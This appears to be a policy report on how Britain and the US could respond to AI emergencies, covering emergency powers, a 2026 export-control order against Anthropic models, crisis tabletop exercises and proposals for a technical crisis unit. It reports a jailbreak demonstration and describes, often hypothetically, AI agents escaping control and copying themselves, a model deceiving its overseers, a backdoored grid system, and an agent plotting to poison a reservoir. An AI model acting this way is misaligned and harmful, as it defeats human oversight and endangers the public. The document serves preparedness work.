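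Such regulations could probably make a company withdraw a model in Britain. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including the seizure or destruction of property. A minister could use them to order a British data centre to disconnect a customer, or to order a developer with British offices to stop serving the model and hand over its logs. But the longest prison sentence they can impose is three months, which might not do much to deter a large company, and a court can strike the regulations down.

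The greater difficulty is that most of the leading models run on American companies' computers. British regulations could bind an American company's London office and make internet providers block its service, but they would not apply to a server in Virginia. To stop a model everywhere, Britain would have to ask the US government or the company.

Ministers have also been reluctant to use the Act. In March 2020 they relied instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, partly because they had known about the virus long enough to legislate in the normal way. The same reasoning would probably rule out emergency regulations for a dangerous AI capability that officials had known about for weeks, but it would not rule them out for AI agents that had escaped only hours earlier.

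The government is reviewing the Act. The review could clarify whether a stolen or uncontrolled model counts as an emergency before it causes damage. Officials could also draft AI regulations now, leaving only the company's name and the date to fill in. In the hypothetical Saturday scenario, where the number of machines doubled every six hours, a ready draft that saved three hours would have kept the total about 30 per cent lower.

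### American powers written for other purposes

The US government has no equivalent general power to make temporary laws. The president has to find a statute that fits, and the three main candidates were all written for other purposes.

| Power | How it could help in an AI emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, under a 2018 law | Officials can require a licence at once, from one company, before foreigners may have a product | It covers exports, so Americans could go on using a model at home |
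| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The government can put its own orders first, for example for computing power, and demand information from industry | Congress wrote it to make companies produce things rather than stop |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | After declaring a national emergency, the president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |

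The Defense Production Act could be useful in the response. If CISA needed thousands of processors overnight to search hacked networks, the president could require a cloud company to fill that order before those of its other customers. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to require reports from companies training very large models, but Donald Trump revoked it in 2025. Using the Act to switch a model off would require a much broader reading of the law.

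The emergency economic powers would fit a foreign gang using an American model better than an accident in a Californian laboratory. They exempt "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this exemption as a serious obstacle, since an AI model's answers may qualify. But the Treasury already uses the powers to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia, so they may still work for software.

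### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department chose export controls. On 2 June Trump signed his executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time.

The letter required a licence before any foreigner could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Hundreds of millions of people lost access less than seven hours after the written order.

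The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks gave the government's version. He said a partner trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way to get past its safeguards, and he described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls when it refused.

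Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The directive letter gave no details of the government's concern.

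The company and the government looked at the same demonstration, or something close to it. The government saw a weapon and the company saw routine maintenance, and the public evidence does not settle which was right. The government's order, the fastest of the year, bypassed the National Security Council's committees completely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the House in July that the order had had no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

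The restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. Anthropic announced the same day that the approved users included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Late on 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models, and it restored Fable worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

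### Whether the order was lawful

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department often uses these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

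The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and they are still on its website, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

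The government can reasonably reply that access may give away part of the technology, because a foreign company can imitate a model by querying it millions of times. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because export rules already let companies share a finished program with a foreigner in the United States more freely than its source code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from the program to the code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, might itself be controlled technology, but the letter named the models and not their answers.

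The department also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, which applies to certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule could justify keeping the model from a Chinese spy agency, but it is much harder to see how it covers a civilian user in Canada. On 23 June an American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, before the case had gone far.

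These doubts did not delay the order, because Anthropic chose to comply. In an emergency, such compliance may be all the government needs. But a company that thought it was being punished, or expected to lose billions, might well go to court the same evening.

The order would also have worked poorly in other emergencies. It became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. A company that checked passports could have blocked foreigners and left the model running for everyone else. An export licence requirement would not have applied to agents that had escaped onto rented servers in Texas. The order might even have hurt the response, because it locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been best placed to fix the fault. The power suits a public model newly found to have a dangerous capability, but if control were lost on American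 machines, the US government would still depend mostly on the companies' consent.

### What Britain could add

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's September 2025 report proposes a more direct approach. According to Whittaker's summary, it asks Parliament for emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government.

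The powers would be most useful in sequence, starting with the power to demand information. In the hypothetical Saturday scenario, officials spent the morning relying on what the developer chose to tell them. With that power, they could have required the developer to hand over its logs and a list of the cloud accounts involved. With a power to direct the company, they could then have made it revoke the agents' passwords. They would have restricted access to the model only if those steps had failed.

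The Centre's wider framework, modelled on Britain's approach to biological security, combines these emergency powers with measures to anticipate threats, prevent them and prepare for those that can't be prevented. It also calls for a published national AI security strategy and for leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. TIME suggested that other countries with limited authority over AI companies might copy the idea.

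Parliament has since debated a blunter version. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency" (reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*). In June he told the Commons that no such power existed. He wanted ministers to be able to use it before something went wrong, if there was enough evidence that it would, as well as afterwards (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

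The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get it elsewhere. This is a good argument about a model that can help someone design a pathogen, because the person could use it from another country, but a weak one about agents spreading through British data centres, where responders need to turn off the local machines.

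Ministers may still be considering the subject. A week earlier, they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October, according to the Cabinet Office, AI minister Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

### Abuse, vagueness and the people who rely on a model

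The June order gave critics of emergency powers most of their best examples. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened of the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Officials may have been sincere, but they gave no public reasons that could have answered this suspicion.

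Without a standard, other developers also could not tell what they had to do to avoid a similar letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary scheme had turned into compulsory licensing. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models and decided not to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

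Emergency orders can also harm users. Anthropic's customers had at most a few hours' warning, on a Friday evening. Defenders of power stations and water systems waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos, although they most needed a model that finds flaws. A power like Sobel's could do more damage, because one data centre may hold the records of hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the dangerous model.

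Most of the critics want governments to have some power. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power that relied on third-party assessments and included protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to write the standards. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step, having the Commerce Department publish the technical features that worry it so that every developer knows the limits. In Britain, a University of Exeter report calls for planned wartime powers to be just, effective and reversible, with democratic oversight.

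Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act already has several of these protections, and they would work well for AI. An order could expire after a week or two unless Parliament or a court confirmed it. The government could be required to give the company its technical evidence within a day, in confidence if necessary, and to get a second opinion from the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Hospitals and network defenders could be exempt from the start. None of this would delay the first order, because everything except the exemptions would happen afterwards.

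### The bills before Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on advanced AI, and none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. Any of the three would give a future commerce secretary a firmer basis than export law for an order like the one in June, and would cover American users as well as foreigners.

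The bills differ in what they would require before an emergency. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, which could catch a dangerous capability before the model left the laboratory. It would help less with agents that escaped during a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave more to the regulator's judgement during an emergency.

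The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would do the most to address late notice. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders by doing things nobody intended. An evaluator in OpenAI's offices might have told Washington about the Medicare breach in the middle of August, and perhaps pressed the company to look for such breaches sooner. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it this month.

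## Exercises that put officials in an AI crisis

A rehearsal can show a crisis committee which powers and plans it lacks before anyone gets hurt. RAND's Infinite Potential series contains the exercises that most closely resemble an American crisis meeting. Players sit around a table for two hours, hear about an invented emergency and debate what to do. About a year into the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions, nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated web page, puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

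### The robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had to recommend to the president how to respond. They did not prepare beforehand, and each of the two turns gave them at most about an hour for the briefing and debate.

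In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

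RAND filled 50 seats across the four sessions. Current or former officials took 17, including seven people who had served as principals, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the other 33. Nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

### Who did it

Every group wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and that the United States would have to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They would want a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and would need China's immediate help to lock down networks if the culprit was a runaway AI.

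The players partly got around this by looking for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. But they also feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive measures. This is dangerous because a committee may feel the most pressure to strike before it knows who attacked.

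Attribution was prominent partly because RAND withheld the culprit's identity and then asked the players to consider it. The more informative result is that their answers led to such different policies. The players also received a confirmed answer after only a week, whereas METR's investigators thought that a full inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in could take weeks or months. Even in that week, if the agents had doubled every 24 hours, there would have been 128 times as many by the second meeting.

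### What to switch off

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most exposed or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also had no estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers as well as American ones.

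Some players suggested building physical off switches into such machines, because an intruder could disable a software switch. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about the government requiring shutdown switches across many products.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over an area and could also wreck the hospital equipment the players were trying to protect. All four groups wanted a back channel to China on runaway AI to be set up well before an emergency.

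Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to organise a response. A government could reduce that problem fairly cheaply by preparing a separate communications system, but a committee that noticed it halfway through an emergency would be in serious trouble. A single group can easily miss a problem like this, which is a good reason to run the same scenario with several groups.

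Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that this could destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

### Relying on the company's word

Officials in Europe faced a slower but perhaps more realistic problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

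The players lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance. The Amber Book's advice to activate COBR when in doubt would have helped, because it lets officials meet before they have settled the question.

They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had made a mistake and harming a company it regarded as a strategic asset. Britain's AI Taskforce could face a similar conflict.

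In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone could download its weights. The players then lost most of the leverage they had over FlowGPT, because an order to one company would not recall the copies. A committee that had spent the first turn negotiating with the developer would need a new plan, such as protecting the most likely targets.

The officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. In December 2026 the public got a mix of warning and silence, when the NSA issued an urgent notice about encryption and NIST said almost nothing.

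The players also struggled to work with allies. They disagreed over whether to share intelligence with a few trusted governments or more widely, including with possible adversaries, and negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes similar trouble at a NATO simulation in Poland, where some teams joined remotely from their own countries and struggled to coordinate across time zones. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

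Independent technical advice would help in many of these cases, but it would not settle every argument. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. The players wanted to know whether either claim was credible, and specialists could help them judge that. But the players also disagreed about what mattered most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

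*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, but their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak. Existing health agencies could do much of that work without a new AI body.

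### What the games leave out

RAND's exercises begin with the committee already in session, so nobody has to notice strange traffic on a server, decide whether to wake a duty officer or reach a secretary of state who is on a plane. The games therefore show more about what a committee would want to know and order than about how long it would take to hear of an emergency, which took up most of the time in July 2026.

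The players also know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and they go home after two hours. A real committee might be more cautious about a shutdown, or more tired and less careful by the second night. Fifty people are too few to estimate how often officials would choose one option over another. The researchers also chose to emphasise loss of control, while accepting that it was unclear how such an event might unfold. Girven says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction. The findings are most reliable as a list of gaps, such as the lack of a shutdown plan or a contact in Beijing, that officials can check against what they have.

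A fixed script also prevents players from learning whether their decision was any good, because the agents spread in the second turn whatever the players decided in the first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to fix this by using an AI agent as the opponent. In its *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played the US government on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027.

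Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and needed three more tokens than its opponent on a target to win it. The members of Congress spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. It then widened its attack to the shipping industry's software, and in the third move corrupted the data that officials would use to schedule cargo. The players could see their opponent exploit the gaps they had left. But the token rules simplified the world a great deal, and the players were legislators dividing up defences rather than a crisis committee deciding whom to call.

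Companies were also missing from many of these games, although they would hold most of the evidence. CISA included them in its first AI exercise, in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. OpenAI and Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose further details of the incident at the time, which is normal for such exercises but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the participants did.

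CISA reports in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it has held two such exercises. They let engineers and officials meet people they might have to call in an emergency, a benefit that RAND's games mostly lack. CISA's staff losses have probably reduced that benefit.

### Nothing yet on the scale of Pegasus

Britain tests its ordinary crisis system on a much larger scale. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, simulated a pandemic in which an invented enterovirus spread from a fictional island. It was a Tier 1 exercise, which *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* (Marsh, 2025) defines as a national exercise in which ministers take part and COBR activates. Every government department and the devolved governments took part, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The three main days covered the virus's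 emergence (18 September), the attempt to contain it (9 October) and the effort to limit the harm (30 October).

According to government figures given in a Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), each phase of the exercise involved 6,000 professionals, and 2,000 members of the public contributed through focus groups and surveys. *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes an exercise of similar size, in which the EU rehearsed its response to attacks on rail and shipping networks.

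| Exercise | Who took part | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 players in four groups | Two hours per group |
| FlowGPT exercises in Europe, published 2026 | 15 to 20 officials in each of three countries | Two turns |
| CISA's first AI exercise, 2024 | More than 50 specialists | Four hours |
| Exercise Pegasus, 2025 | 6,000 professionals in each phase | Three main days over six weeks |
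| Cyber Europe 2026 | More than 5,000 people | Two days |

In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer Baroness Finn objected that Pegasus took place on separate days with long breaks, whereas a real pandemic is relentless. Baroness Anderson, replying for the government, said the exercise was partly meant to make sure the right people and processes were in place and that the people knew each other. Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said local emergency planners were clearer about their roles afterwards but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

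Large exercises can change policy. National Health Executive reported that the government's new pandemic strategy drew heavily on early findings from Exercise Pegasus. The strategy includes plans to draft a bill that would give ministers a ready set of legal options for different pathogens. An AI exercise could likewise show lawyers which emergency regulations to draft in advance.

There is no known public record of an AI exercise on this scale in Britain or the United States. The UK AI Security Institute helped run a simulated AI crisis for senior officials from three other countries, but no similar session for British ministers is publicly known. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied in March. He described research at the institute but mentioned no exercise.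 That July the government's science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), but these are for testing long-term policy.

In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI ran a full-day session with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet. Participants explored possible futures, and the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start preparing immediately for the most difficult ones.

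Britain could run an AI exercise as part of its national programme, under which the government has promised one Tier 1 exercise a year. Dan Jarvis said in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025) that the government chooses subjects partly by looking for gaps in its capabilities. The Cabinet Office described such a gap in October, when it warned about fast-moving incidents involving AI agents.

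Albiston Shadow, a large exercise planned for 2027, could also include AI. It will last several days and involve ministers and hundreds of officials in a response to "hybrid" attacks, which fall short of open war (Defence Online, 2026). Haynes (2026) reported in *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* that the government has not said which threats it will simulate. The organisers could add a scenario in which AI agents spread through rented servers and nobody is sure whether a hostile state sent them.

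An AI exercise would need to run continuously and start without warning, though it would not need 6,000 people. A developer's on-call engineer could phone the government at 1am on a Saturday with a confusing report, and observers could time how long the news took to reach the COBR Unit, a technical specialist and a minister. The cloud companies would have to take part too, so officials could find out whether anyone there would answer the phone and agree to cut off a customer.

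## Proposals for a technical crisis unit

In RAND Europe's exercises, officials had to accept a developer's account of its own model because they had no one who could check it. Proposals for fixing this follow three designs. A government could keep its existing crisis committee and give it an AI plan, named leads and training. It could prepare outside specialists to join the government within days, known as surge capacity. Or it could employ a standing unit with its own computers and its own access to AI companies. The second and third designs would create a technical crisis unit, a team of AI specialists who diagnose an AI emergency and help end it.

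### Where the idea came from

Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency unit for the United States in 2024. They borrowed their method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. They described three plausible emergencies: a loss of control over an AI system, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the federal government would notice it, what it could do and where it would fail.

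In their loss-of-control scenario, an AI company's new model makes its research ten times faster, up from two or three times with the previous model. Tests suggest that the new model can almost reliably deceive the scientists overseeing it, and the safety teams fear it may soon copy itself to another data centre. The model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. The company uses it anyway because it expects a less careful competitor to build something similar. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

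A crisis committee can't help until one of those employees contacts it, so several of the ten recommendations deal with warning. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular interviews between officials and developers' staff, a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside AI companies, as there are at nuclear plants. The emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. As described, it was closer to a warning office than to a technical team that could analyse a misbehaving model.

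In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* divided the job differently, giving the leading role to an existing body, the Commerce Department's testing centre. RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, had pointed to a missing threshold and weak independent checking. Officials could write a threshold into a plan in a few weeks, but independent checking requires people who can test models, and the proposals differ mainly in where those people would come from.

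### A plan, named leads and training

The simplest design leaves the National Security Council and COBR as they are. Both already have officials on watch day and night, secure rooms and direct access to the head of government. A new organisation would take years to earn the same standing. For an AI emergency, the two bodies mostly lack preparation, which a president or prime minister could order immediately.

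A useful plan would be short. It would name the official who takes the first call from an AI company and the department that leads until the facts are clearer. It would set a threshold for waking ministers and list what officials may do before ministers meet. Lawyers would attach draft orders under whatever emergency powers the government has. Steps like these accounted for most of the time the government could have saved in the invented Saturday scenario, and none of them needed an AI specialist.

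The July break-in at Hugging Face also supports this design. Even a skilled team of engineers on standby in Washington would have made no difference in the twelve days before OpenAI recognised its own agents, unless the team had been monitoring OpenAI's systems.

Some training has already begun. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House told the intelligence director and the defense secretary to develop an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. The curriculum covers how to use AI systems and what the most advanced ones can and cannot do. Its main purpose is to spread the use of AI, but a Situation Room duty officer who had taken the course should ask better questions when a cloud company calls about odd traffic.

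But a course will not teach that officer to read an agent's logs. METR's specialists needed six days and a lot of help from AI to get through OpenAI's transcripts. The plan can name the testing centre as the place to call, but the centre had just over 20 staff in late 2025, and they had other work.

### Surge capacity

In November 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and partners including LawAI, a legal research institute, published *Building AI Surge Capacity*. It is the most detailed study of how the US government could bring in outside specialists during an AI crisis. The researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and examined each hiring route in federal law.

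They began with seven crises that they considered plausible within two to five years.

| Crisis | What AI specialists would do |
|---|---|
| A public model pieces together secrets about American spy satellites from open sources | Find out what it revealed and to whom, and check other models |
| A Pentagon warning system raises unfounded alarms and hides its reasoning | Establish whether an attack or a fault caused this, and restore human checks |
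| A hostile state triggers a hidden back door in an AI system that protects the power grid | Look for the back door while the power stays on, and design a manual override |
| An American spying agent escapes from a test and copies itself around the world | Work out how to recognise the copies so that companies can cut them off |
| Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and put its weights online | Judge the danger and help other companies tighten their security |
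| An attacker gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to make and release a pathogen | Trace which model helped, and close the gap |
| A drug company's agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir | Shut the agent down and search for its other plans |

The power grid case shows why a committee might need such people within hours. A foreign adversary has just invaded an American ally, and grid operators see small, unexplained changes in the flow of power, but the AI system that should detect attacks reports nothing wrong. The system may be helping the attackers if the operators leave it on, but turning it off would remove their best means of spotting threats across the grid during a crisis. Ministers or Cabinet secretaries could not settle this by debate, because the answer depends on whether someone has tampered with the model.

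The study sorts the necessary skills into eight groups. People who test models and probe them for weaknesses are needed in all seven crises, and safety researchers in six. This overlap is encouraging for anyone designing a small team, but it is weaker evidence that governments need one, because the study deliberately uses crises in which AI specialists could help a lot.

Most such specialists work outside government, and bringing them in is slow. The times below are typical ranges drawn from published guides and interviews.

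| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Hiring through one of the faster federal routes | Three to six months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence | At least six months, often a year or more |
| Getting a new agency to accept an existing clearance | Weeks or months in some cases |
| Passes, computers and accounts | A few weeks |
| Choosing a contractor from scratch | Up to two years in some cases |

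Some recruitment steps can overlap, and an interim clearance can save several months. Even so, if a government started recruiting on the first day of an AI emergency, its specialists would probably arrive after it was over.

The three most promising hiring routes all have limits. An agency can borrow someone from a university or nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the lender can keep paying the salary. The Act excludes companies, however, so an engineer from Anthropic couldn't come on loan. An agency could hire that engineer as an expert or consultant, but not to do work that regular staff already do, such as filling in for a missing government tester. Schedule A usually allows a wider range of work, but the engineer would have to accept a salary paid entirely by the government.

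Many of the best people could not get a security clearance, because only US citizens qualify and most AI researchers with doctorates in the US were born abroad. Past drug use excludes or discourages others, and agencies judge it by different standards.

The study recommends that agencies list the AI specialists they already have, since interviewees knew of no complete list of those with security clearances. Agencies should also put outside experts on retainer in advance. Congress or the government's personnel office should create a hiring route for AI crises that includes company staff. Agencies should grant these people security clearances faster and employ recruiters who can judge how good an AI researcher is.

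The sixth and most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. Vetting and security clearance are slow, so the government would complete them before an emergency. Members would keep their normal jobs until called, train together regularly, and receive pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The researchers think a reserve might be enough by itself, though they do not say this of the other five recommendations.

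The proposals also give reasons to prefer a reserve to a large permanent staff. The government could not afford to pay hundreds of specialists anything close to company salaries. Knowledge of the newest models is also mostly inside the companies that build them, and someone who left a year ago may already be out of date.

### The reserve that Trump ordered

NSPM-11 adopted the idea seven months later. The White House gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until early October 2026, but required it only to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among its practical problems.

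Some details first became public on Tuesday 1 December, when the personnel office briefly published a draft recruitment page at scout.gov, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Sun. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. A spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected Trump's order.

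Almost six months after the memorandum, the reserve had a draft web page and no publicly known members. It is unclear whether recruits must already hold a clearance or would get one after applying. If they must already hold one, the reserve could start quickly but would exclude many engineers who have never worked with the government. Otherwise, anyone who applied this month might not have a Top Secret clearance until summer 2027 or later.

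The focus on the Defense Department is also a problem, because most AI emergencies would start at a company. Under PPD-41, the directive on cyber incidents, the FBI and CISA would lead, and they would need a way to borrow the reservists that same night. The study compared the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and NIST (the standards agency that contains the testing centre) as possible hosts for a reserve, but did not include the Defense Department.

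Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. She argued that part-time volunteers often fall short when agencies lack skilled staff of their own. Contracting rules support her point. An agency that uses contractors for critical work must have employees who know enough to judge that work and suggest alternatives. Contractors also may not direct federal staff. If 30 contractors arrived at an agency where nobody could supervise them, they would either wait for instructions or make the decisions themselves.

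### A standing unit

The main argument for a permanent unit is that its staff could get to know a model before it caused trouble. If they had tested a developer's latest agent in March and it escaped in May, they would already know how it tends to behave and which of the developer's engineers to call. A reservist who arrived on the second day of the emergency would first have to read the model's documentation.

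The unit need not be large. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 people, so keeping five specialists on duty at all times would take 21. At the 2025 salary limit for federal consultants, about $163,000, they would cost $3.4 million a year, roughly a third of the testing centre's budget. Top researchers at the leading companies can earn $1 million or more, which would raise the cost to at least $21 million. The study's warning about cost is therefore convincing for hundreds of specialists but much less so for a core of 20. The unit could be smaller still if one person kept watch overnight and called the others in.

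Hiring on this scale has worked before. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The Trump administration's successor programme, the Tech Force, is meant to be much larger but is aimed mainly at people early in their careers. Some of these recruits would be very useful, but a crisis unit would also need a few people who have spent years working on large AI projects.

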